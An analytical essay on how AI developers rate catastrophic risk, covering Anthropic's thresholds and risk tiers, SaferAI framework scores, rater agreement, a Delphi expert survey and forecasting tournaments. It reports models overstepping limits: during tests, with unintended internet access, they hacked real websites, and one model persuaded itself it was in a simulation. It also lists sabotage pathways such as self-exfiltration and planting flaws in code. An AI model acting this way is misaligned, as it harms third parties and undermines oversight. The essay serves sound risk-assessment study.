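The fourth threshold has the most exact numbers. A model counts as a replacement for the research staff only if it costs no more than about five times as much as they do. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold in that year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the overall pace has to rise, so the company would not consider the threshold crossed if progress without AI had slowed to half its old speed and AI tools had only brought it back to normal.

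No one can derive a probability of catastrophe from these numbers, which describe the speed and cost of research, or from the test results that Anthropic compares with the threshold. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes one of these tests, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. An internal model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

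### Why the thresholds leave out probability

Crossing a threshold is compatible with very different levels of risk. Take a model that raises a novice's chance of a successful biological attack from 0.01% to 0.5%. These invented figures show the chance of at least one successful attack in a year, first with no safeguards and then with safeguards that deny the model's help to 95% of the people who want it:

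| People who try each year | No safeguards | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 39% | 3.4% |

The model has the same ability in all four cells, so it has crossed the threshold in each, yet the highest risk is more than a thousand times the lowest. To choose between the rows, a developer needs to know how many people would try, and it probably knows less about that than an intelligence agency does.

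The main argument for thresholds based on ability is that a developer can test what a model does, repeat the test on the next model and let outsiders check the result. Two experts whose estimates of the number of would-be attackers differ by a factor of a hundred can still agree that a novice using the model completed a laboratory protocol. These thresholds also apply before anyone has been hurt, which matters when the first accident could be irreversible.

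But ease of testing also affects which dangers developers examine. Anthropic's fourth threshold covers research in energy, robotics, weapons and AI, though for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because AI's abilities there are easier to assess.

Stelling and colleagues object that a company that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't examine that tolerance or tell when it loosens. If a company published the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack it would accept, everyone could see if that figure rose from 0.1% to 1%, but a company that says only that its safeguards are "sufficient" could make the same change without revising its statement.

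Thresholds can also miss harm that begins before a model reaches them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's February argument about automated research for this, arguing that AI could substantially speed up AI development, and so contribute to the danger, well before it replaces every researcher.

Companies also rewrite their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the one for novel weapons, and thezvi worries that it now covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways a model might help. Thezvi expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. Either decision may be sensible, but a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when the company would rather release the model, and it is much less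 useful if the company can reinterpret it then.

### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections against biological misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, although it hadn't established that this had happened. This shifts the burden of proof toward showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a developer that waits for proof of the ability may first see it used in an attack.

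Extra safeguards can be worthwhile even if the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 million, and going without them when the model has crossed the threshold causes $100 million in damage on average. They are then worth adding whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1%. A company that puts the chance at 2% and one that puts it at 90% would both add them, and both could truthfully say that they "cannot rule out" a crossing. Readers can tell from the phrase why a company added safeguards, but they learn little about how likely the company thinks a crossing is.

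It also concerns only the model's ability, so "cannot rule out" doesn't belong in the likelihood column of a threat assessment.

More models will fall into this category as tests get too easy. If a model solves only 30% of a test's tasks, the result can show that it lacks an ability, but once models solve all of them, the test can't distinguish a model that can barely do the tasks from one that could do much harder ones. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached this point, and that the company kept its "low" rating in that area with noticeably less confidence.

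Anthropic had met the difficulty earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. I think this was a reasonable response, because the company acted on its doubt without claiming to have settled it, but someone who looked only at the tier would not have known about it.

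### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's system accounts for likelihood in its risk reports. The company must publish one every three to six months, rating the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied. The August 2026 report covers three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Some readers count four because Anthropic rates known and novel weapons separately.

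Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the first of these. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its earlier assessments of much the same danger went like this:

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
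| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first rating, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) contains the third. In April the company already believed that the risk had risen, but not by enough to change the label. The label changed in August, so a reader who followed only the labels would think the whole increase happened then.

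Anthropic defined the thing it was rating quite carefully. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that risk here means the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour, after subtracting what safeguards prevent. This is expected harm, and Anthropic divides it into three parts:

- harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of eight listed pathways, such as undermining safety research, planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's systems
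- harm from such misalignment through any other pathway
- harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered

It then splits the first part by type of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. For each type,

risk = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented

The post gives these ratings for the factors:

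| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | | Low |

The structure is useful because it shows a critic exactly which factor to dispute, but the ratings are too vague to multiply. Thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. In the second row, "very low" might mean 0.1% or 1%, and the harm, which is unrated, might be 10 million deaths or 1 billion. If safeguards fail to prevent 30% of the harm, the expected deaths are 3,000 with the lower figures and 3 million with the higher ones.

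Much of the argument also depends on a single claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If this is true, the absence of observed plotting is good evidence that there is none. If it is false, several of the other claims fail with it, as Anthropic acknowledges. With invented figures, suppose there is a 95% chance that the claim is true. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% if it is true and 2% if it is false:

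0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%

More than 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. If doubt about the claim grows from 5% to 10%, the total almost doubles, to 0.21%, although the argument hasn't changed.

### What the incidents changed

The incidents gave Anthropic reason for doubt, particularly about its ability to detect problems. Its models had unintended internet access during tests and hacked real websites in three cases, according to thezvi. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar says that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then convinced itself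 that it was still in a simulation.

These incidents bear on Anthropic's rating only indirectly, because the threat it rated excludes honest mistakes and it doesn't treat cyberattack as a separate threat model. One argument supporting the rating has four steps: a misaligned model would have to try more than once, some attempts would fall where Anthropic is monitoring, the company would notice at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. Even if each step is 90% likely given the ones before it, the argument has only a 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% chance of holding. Three months without noticing an intrusion is a reason to lower the probability of the third step, though monitoring of outside tests may differ from monitoring of the company's internal work.

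Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old label and attributed the higher one to increased uncertainty. This distinction is odd because the risk is defined as expected harm, which already includes uncertainty about the arguments. In the calculation above, greater doubt directly raised the risk.

Thezvi objects that if "low" means the same thing throughout, the total risk could never have been "very low", with or without the incidents. Anthropic rated one of the total's three parts, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and a sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts. Thezvi is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although without definitions of the ratings it is hard to know how far apart the two judgements are.

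A reader could reasonably conclude from the change of label that Anthropic had become less confident, but couldn't tell whether expected harm had risen by a tenth or tenfold. Nor could the reader tell how much of the change was due to the new models, since February's rating was mainly about Opus 4.6 and August's was about Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February had also called the threat "sabotage", so anyone comparing the two ratings needs to check that the definitions match. And "low" for misalignment can't be equated with "low" for automated research, because the two ratings aren't defined by a shared number of deaths or probability.

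The evidence was also incomplete, because Anthropic published the report before reviewing the records of another incident, which involved Mythos 5 in cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The August rating covered only models that existed at the time, not the more capable ones that Anthropic might build next.

A second rating changed with less publicity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the company's biological safeguards that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. After learning of the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons to "low", according to ai.rud.is. The rating rose because the February assessment had relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working, not because the models had become more capable. An assessor who adopts a developer's rating therefore also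 accepts the developer's assumptions about how well its filters work.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the frameworks of twelve developers to find out what the companies had committed to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

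Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

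By copying its competitors, a company could score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the area that includes setting tiers, because most of what the risk analysis criteria require isn't in any company's framework. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that are still being developed.

Under the criteria for risk analysis, a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a matching measure of how well its safeguards work. Finally, it should model how harm would happen to show that safeguards of that strength keep the risk below the stated limit. For example, a company might promise that once novices with its model can complete half of a laboratory protocol, its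 filters will stop 99% of expert attempts to get around them. Without the modelling, nobody can justify choosing 99% rather than 90% or 99.99%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic's undefined "low" is so far typical of the industry, though Anthropic at least publishes the argument behind it.

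The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, and Siméon Campos is an author of both works, so the low scores partly reflect how far companies differ from one group's idea of good practice. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which introduced the risk reports. I trust the finding on risk tolerance more than the ranking, because anyone can check that finding by looking for a number in the frameworks.

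### Developers rating their own products

A developer that rates its own model designs the tests, interprets the results and earns money if the model is released. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with the risk from other companies' models.

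Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they can all weaken their standards together. Anthropic now commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. But it has also dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safeguards. It reasons that if one careful company paused, the least careful could set the pace of development. This may be right, but it means that reaching a higher tier no longer automatically triggers a pause.

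Self-rating does have one advantage. Anthropic's staff can see training records, internal incidents and unreleased models that an outsider might never hear about. They also disclosed the failure of the biological filters, even though it made the company look bad. An independent assessor without access would have had little chance of finding that failure. The strongest arrangement is therefore an outside reviewer with the same access as the staff.

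Anthropic has had METR review its risk reporting. It shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's later review of the February 2026 section on automated research had a more visible effect. METR judged that the section's main evidence, a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer, about 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more finely graded answers.

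METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* then took account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still wanted better surveys and more sources. The review improved the record but, as far as the published documents show, did not change a tier.

Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report also omits information that a reader would need to assess the risk. Anthropic itself judges whether its model meets the first condition, and its executives, board or trust judge the second. A model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not require a review. The trust can ask for one at any time, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report.

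When a review takes place, the reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can have no close personal ties there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer may publish its disagreements, and must say whether any of the redactions are relevant to those disagreements.

The timing of the review is a weaker point. The policy asks for public comments within 30 days of the reviewer receiving the report, and requires Anthropic only to try to have the review finished before the board and trust consider it. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May. By then Anthropic had assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and given it the same "very low" label.

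## How far the ratings can be trusted

Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was the judgement of a few people, and another group with the same evidence might have chosen a different rating. Anyone who relies on a rating needs to know whether other raters would choose the same tier, whether the same rater would choose it again some months later, and whether it is right.

A good result on repeatability, agreement between raters or accuracy is only weak evidence of a good result on the others. A rater who calls every threat "high" gives perfectly repeatable ratings, but most of them may be wrong. Two raters who learned about bioweapons from the same misleading article may agree because they share its mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because when two raters give a threat different tiers, at most one of them can be right. If they agree on 65% of threats, their average accuracy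 can't exceed 65% plus half of the remaining 35%, or 82.5%, and it could be far lower.

An assessor can measure agreement in an afternoon by asking a colleague to rate the same list, and repeatability by asking the colleague to rate it again a few months later. Measuring accuracy requires waiting to see what happens, and catastrophes may always be too rare to show whether their ratings were right.

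### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, each sort the same 20 threats into three tiers:

| | Ben: critical | Ben: high | Ben: medium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: critical | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Ana: high | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Ana: medium | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on the 4 + 5 + 4 = 13 threats along the diagonal, so their raw agreement is 65%. Some of that would happen by luck. Ana and Ben each call 30% of the threats critical, so if they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would say "critical" 9% of the time. Adding the other two tiers gives the agreement to expect from chance:

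(0.30 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.45) + (0.30 × 0.25) = 34.5%

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (0.65 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

This version treats every disagreement as equally bad, but all seven of Ana and Ben's disagreements are between neighbouring tiers. Linearly weighted kappa gives half credit for those. Observed agreement rises to 0.65 + (0.5 × 0.35) = 0.825. Random labels would put the raters one tier apart 49% of the time, so chance agreement rises too, to 0.345 + (0.5 × 0.49) = 0.59, and

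weighted kappa = (0.825 − 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.57

Another common version gives three-quarters credit for neighbouring tiers, which raises the result to 0.70. The same 20 pairs of ratings produce 65%, 0.47, 0.57 or 0.70 depending on the measure, so readers learn very little from a report that gives only "agreement of 0.70". The best measure depends on how people will use the tiers. If only critical threats receive money, the disagreements that matter are about whether a threat is critical. Ana and Ben agree on this for 16 of the 20 threats, with a kappa of 0.52.

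Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the threats belong in one tier. Suppose two raters assess 20 threats. They both call 18 of them critical but disagree on the other two, with each rater calling one "critical" and the other "high". Raw agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05, which makes the raters look slightly worse than random. The list has too few lesser threats to show whether the raters would recognise one.

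A single figure also doesn't show how raters disagree. If Ana always chooses the tier above Ben's, their raw agreement is zero even though they rank the threats identically. Clearer anchors would probably fix that, but would help little if two raters disagreed about which threats are worse. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.47 is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 threats. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.78. Assessors should publish the whole table so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

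### What happened when analysts scored the same flaws twice

Software security has better evidence on these questions than AI risk does. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, a system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Each participant scored a few flaws from short written descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings.

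The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating, and the share of ratings that changed may be much smaller. The researchers had planned for each person to rate four flaws. If each rating had an independent 25% chance of changing, about 68% of people (1 − 0.75⁴) would change at least one. Even so, a rating with a one-in-four chance of changing when the flaw hasn't changed is a poor basis for deciding what to repair first.

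Three of the eight CVSS metrics caused trouble even for common types of flaw: where the attacker must be (Attack Vector), whether a victim has to do something (User Interaction) and how far the damage spreads (Scope). A disagreement about one metric can change the label. The flaw in the earlier example, which anyone on the internet can exploit for complete control, scores 9.8. If an analyst decides that a victim first has to click on something, U in the formula drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, which moves the flaw from critical to high. If an analyst instead decides that the attacker must be on a neighbouring network, rather than anywhere on the internet, V drops by the same amount and the score is also 8.8. In a preliminary survey of 18 experienced users, seven said they had difficulty with that distinction, and eight with Scope.

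Using more experienced raters might not reduce errors. Wunder and colleagues found that errors depended more on the metrics than on the raters' experience or knowledge of the official documents, which 30% of participants had never read. For an AI threat assessment, this suggests rewriting confusing questions before looking for better experts.

The study probably overstates how inconsistent CVSS is overall, because the researchers picked types of flaw they expected to cause disagreement. The participants also rated alone, whereas a real evaluation usually involves about ten people, whose discussion may catch some mistakes. Among users, 85% consider CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still find it useful.

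Two earlier studies compared analysts' ratings with those in the National Vulnerability Database, the main American catalogue of software flaws. In one, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from the database's. In the other, computer science students did worse than security professionals, but the professionals' scores also varied widely. Both studies measure agreement with the database, which researchers call accuracy, but the database's official scores are also ratings and may be wrong.

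The same limitation applies to a test of the CVSS formula by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 of the system's maintainers to compare 66 combinations of metric values, which together cover 90% of the flaws in the database. The researchers used a voting procedure to merge the answers into one ordering, then looked for the scores closest to the formula's own that fitted this ordering. The formula's scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most, so the formula reproduces the maintainers' collective judgement well.

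That result is compatible with the inconsistency Wunder and colleagues found. The maintainers started from existing metric values, while the survey participants had to choose their own. A reliable formula still gives unreliable scores if people disagree about what to enter. The test also didn't involve any attacks, so it can't show whether the maintainers are right about which flaws do the most damage.

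Raters of AI threats probably face a harder task than CVSS analysts, who have a specific piece of software, a manual and a short list of choices. Someone rating loss of control may have only a paragraph describing something that has never happened.

### The 2025 Delphi survey

The largest set of ratings for AI threats comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. Its three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 272 experts from 37 countries took part. Each expert rated severity only for the risks, out of 24, that they claimed to know about.

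For each risk, they divided 100 points among the severity levels under two scenarios, both running to September 2030. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
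|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and above 5% for all 24. Mitigations lowered the chance, but it stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

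The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. They thought the most exposed industries were information, finance and national security.

### Whether the data support the ranking

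The top three risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places, and the fifth is only 0.05 of a level behind. Differences this small could easily come from which experts happened to reply. If individual experts' averages typically differed by 0.8 of a level, the mean for a group of 80 would be uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction.

The estimates for catastrophe differ more, but all five intervals contain 17%. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, so the differences are a better test. If we treat the estimates as independent, the probability of catastrophe is between 2 and 15 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities than for false information. The difference between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics runs from about −2 to 12 points, so their true order could be the reverse. The survey therefore supports ranking dangerous capabilities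 above false information on this measure, but not ranking all five.

The choice of measure also affects which risks make the list. AI misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information, but its mean severity left it outside the top five. This can happen when experts expect a risk to do either little harm or an enormous amount. Two invented risks show how:

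| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk F | 0% | 10% | 40% | 37% | 13% | 3.53 |
| Risk M | 10% | 20% | 30% | 23% | 17% | 3.17 |

F has the higher mean. But if each level is 100 times as bad as the one below, M has about 29% more expected harm, because almost all of the harm comes from level 5. For anyone using the survey to prepare for catastrophes, the last column of points is a better basis for ranking the risks than the mean.

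Comparisons between rows are also harder because different people rated different risks. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities. If specialists worry especially about their own subject, and some groups of specialists worry more than others, then part of the difference between rows comes from who rated them. The researchers have published the data, so an analyst could check this by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

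Comparing the two scenarios avoids that difficulty, because the same people rated both. Their mean severity rating for every risk was lower with mitigations, by between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level. But an expert who sees the two questions together will naturally give a lower rating to the scenario with more protection. The researchers also described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another an international treaty. The ratings are decent evidence that experts expect precautions to help, but they only weakly indicate how much any particular precaution would achieve.

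### What experts worried about most

The researchers also asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most from the list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing it, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6% with loss of consensus reality, which means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts.

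Three of these are in the severity table, but two are not, and competitive dynamics and false information have dropped out. The largest mismatch the researchers mention is for overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5% of the votes. The leading risk got only about twice that, and nearly three-quarters of the panel did not pick it. The researchers suggest that the experts may have chosen well-known risks from outside their own field, or had worries that the severity scale didn't cover. Even with the same panel, a tiered assessment based on the first question would put some different threats at the top than one based on the second.

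### Disagreement behind the averages

The experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities averaged 21.5%, but they varied so widely that most weren't near it. The interval around the average, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how far the average might move if the researchers drew another sample of similar experts. Its width depends on how much individual answers vary, and with 120 raters it implies that the answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

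That is a very wide spread around 21.5% for a quantity that can't go below zero. A panel in which 96 people say 8% and 24 people say 75% would have nearly the same average and spread. Its median, the answer of the person in the middle, would be 8%, below the 10% line in the survey's headline. The real answers were surely more varied than that, but the example shows why a report should give the median and the range as well as the average. The researchers say that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

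The finding that every risk has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe also needs careful interpretation. An expert with no firm opinion might spread the points evenly, giving catastrophe 20%. If one rater in four did this and everyone else gave catastrophe zero, the average would be 5%. There is no evidence that a quarter of the panel answered this way, but a minority who were unsure how to answer can produce a low average on such a question.

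The survey has a formal test of consensus for vulnerability and responsibility, but not for severity. To pass, at least 90% of ratings must fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% must equal the median (the supplement says 50%). For vulnerability, each pairing of a risk with a group, such as AI users, has its own median. Among pairings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

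The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That may be true, but the ends of a scale make consensus easier to reach. Suppose that the experts' underlying opinions are equally spread out in both cases, with a standard deviation of one point:

| Centre of the experts' opinions | Choose the median | Within one point of it | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (moderately vulnerable) | 38% | 87% | No |
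| 5.5 (beyond the top of the scale) | 84% | 98% | Yes |

The second group looks more united only because people who would have answered 6 or 7 have to choose 5. This could account for much of the difference between 81% and 14%, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the experts know more about the extreme cases.

More evidence would settle some of these disagreements, such as those over which groups AI systems affect and how badly, because they are largely factual. But experts who know all the facts could still disagree about whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers do with it, because that is mostly a question of values.

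### Who answered, and what changed between rounds

The researchers defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of, experience with or research on the harms of AI. They required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. People who spend years on the harms of AI are probably more worried about them than other AI researchers are.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, supports this. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey can't show why. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it. A panel of specialists would be better informed in the first case but biased in the second.

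The way people joined may have added to this effect. Of the 826 invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Only nine people worked at leading AI companies and twelve in government.

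Dropout was a smaller problem. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If those who finished gave dangerous capabilities an average of 21.5% and those who left would have given 5%, including everyone would lower the average to 18%. The four-fifths of invitees who never responded could have changed the average much more.

Between rounds, the experts saw other participants' comments, an AI-written summary of those comments, and charts of everyone's answers. The paper's main text doesn't report how much the ratings changed, so readers can't tell whether the later rounds made any difference.

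Ratings that barely moved would not prove repeatable, because the survey form filled in each person's earlier answers automatically and an expert in a hurry could leave them there. If the ratings moved closer together, the experts might have corrected misunderstandings or followed the majority. To measure repeatability, researchers would have to give some of the experts a blank form a few weeks later, without showing them anyone's answers.

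Some raters also weren't sure what to measure. One asked whether the survey meant the total harm associated with AI or the extra harm compared with a world without it. The expert's example was a medical formula that underestimates how ill some patients' kidneys are, so fewer of them get transplants. Some of those patients die, but others might have died under the alternative, perhaps because their insurance wouldn't cover a better blood test. Two experts could agree about every death and still give different ratings because they interpreted the question differently.

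### The researchers' cautions and the headlines

According to a footnote in the paper, the percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. In the same footnote, 10% is a reference level for comparing the risks, and small changes in the scale's anchors could move some risks across it. False information is an obvious candidate because its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

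The paper's discussion section makes a bolder claim, that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. It cites two frameworks, both for dams. The project's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the claim, and a heading from MIT Sloan describes catastrophic risks from AI as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

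The footnote is the better guide. Dam engineers can base their estimates on inspections and past failures, so it makes sense to compare those estimates with a fixed limit. The survey's figures depend heavily on who answered and how they read the question. Someone who thinks the true probabilities are only a tenth as large could still consider the risk intolerable, but would need a separate argument for that.

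Readers also can't combine the separate risks into one overall probability. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%. The researchers warn against this inference because they didn't ask about combinations and the outcomes are probably correlated.

### What forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments offer a second set of estimates. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", chosen because they had been unusually good at predicting short-term events. Participants received rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

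At first sight, the tournaments produced much lower estimates than the Delphi survey:

| Who | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Tournament forecasters | AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Tournament specialists | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
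| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The estimates in the first two rows differ by a factor of about 60 to 2,000, but the tournaments' threshold for deaths was 800 times as high as the Delphi panel's. That difference could explain the entire gap if every tenfold increase in deaths made an event 4 to 14 times less likely. We can't tell whether it does, so these figures don't show whether the two groups disagree. The Delphi panel's top level could also be reached through financial loss or the collapse of democracy, which makes reaching it more likely still.

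*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that its results are consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak test, because any estimate above about 2% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%. The platform question it cites also uses different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

The last two rows of the table are easier to compare because both groups answered the same question. The specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different kinds of experts can therefore give very different estimates for the same event, so an assessor who consults only one kind should say so beside the rating.

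### The track record so far

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. No one can check forecasts of it yet, so researchers have to judge forecasters by their predictions of nearer events with clear outcomes.

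Both machine learning researchers and superforecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, the two groups predicted how well AI models would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models did far better than either group had thought likely. By the second year the machine learning researchers' predictions were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

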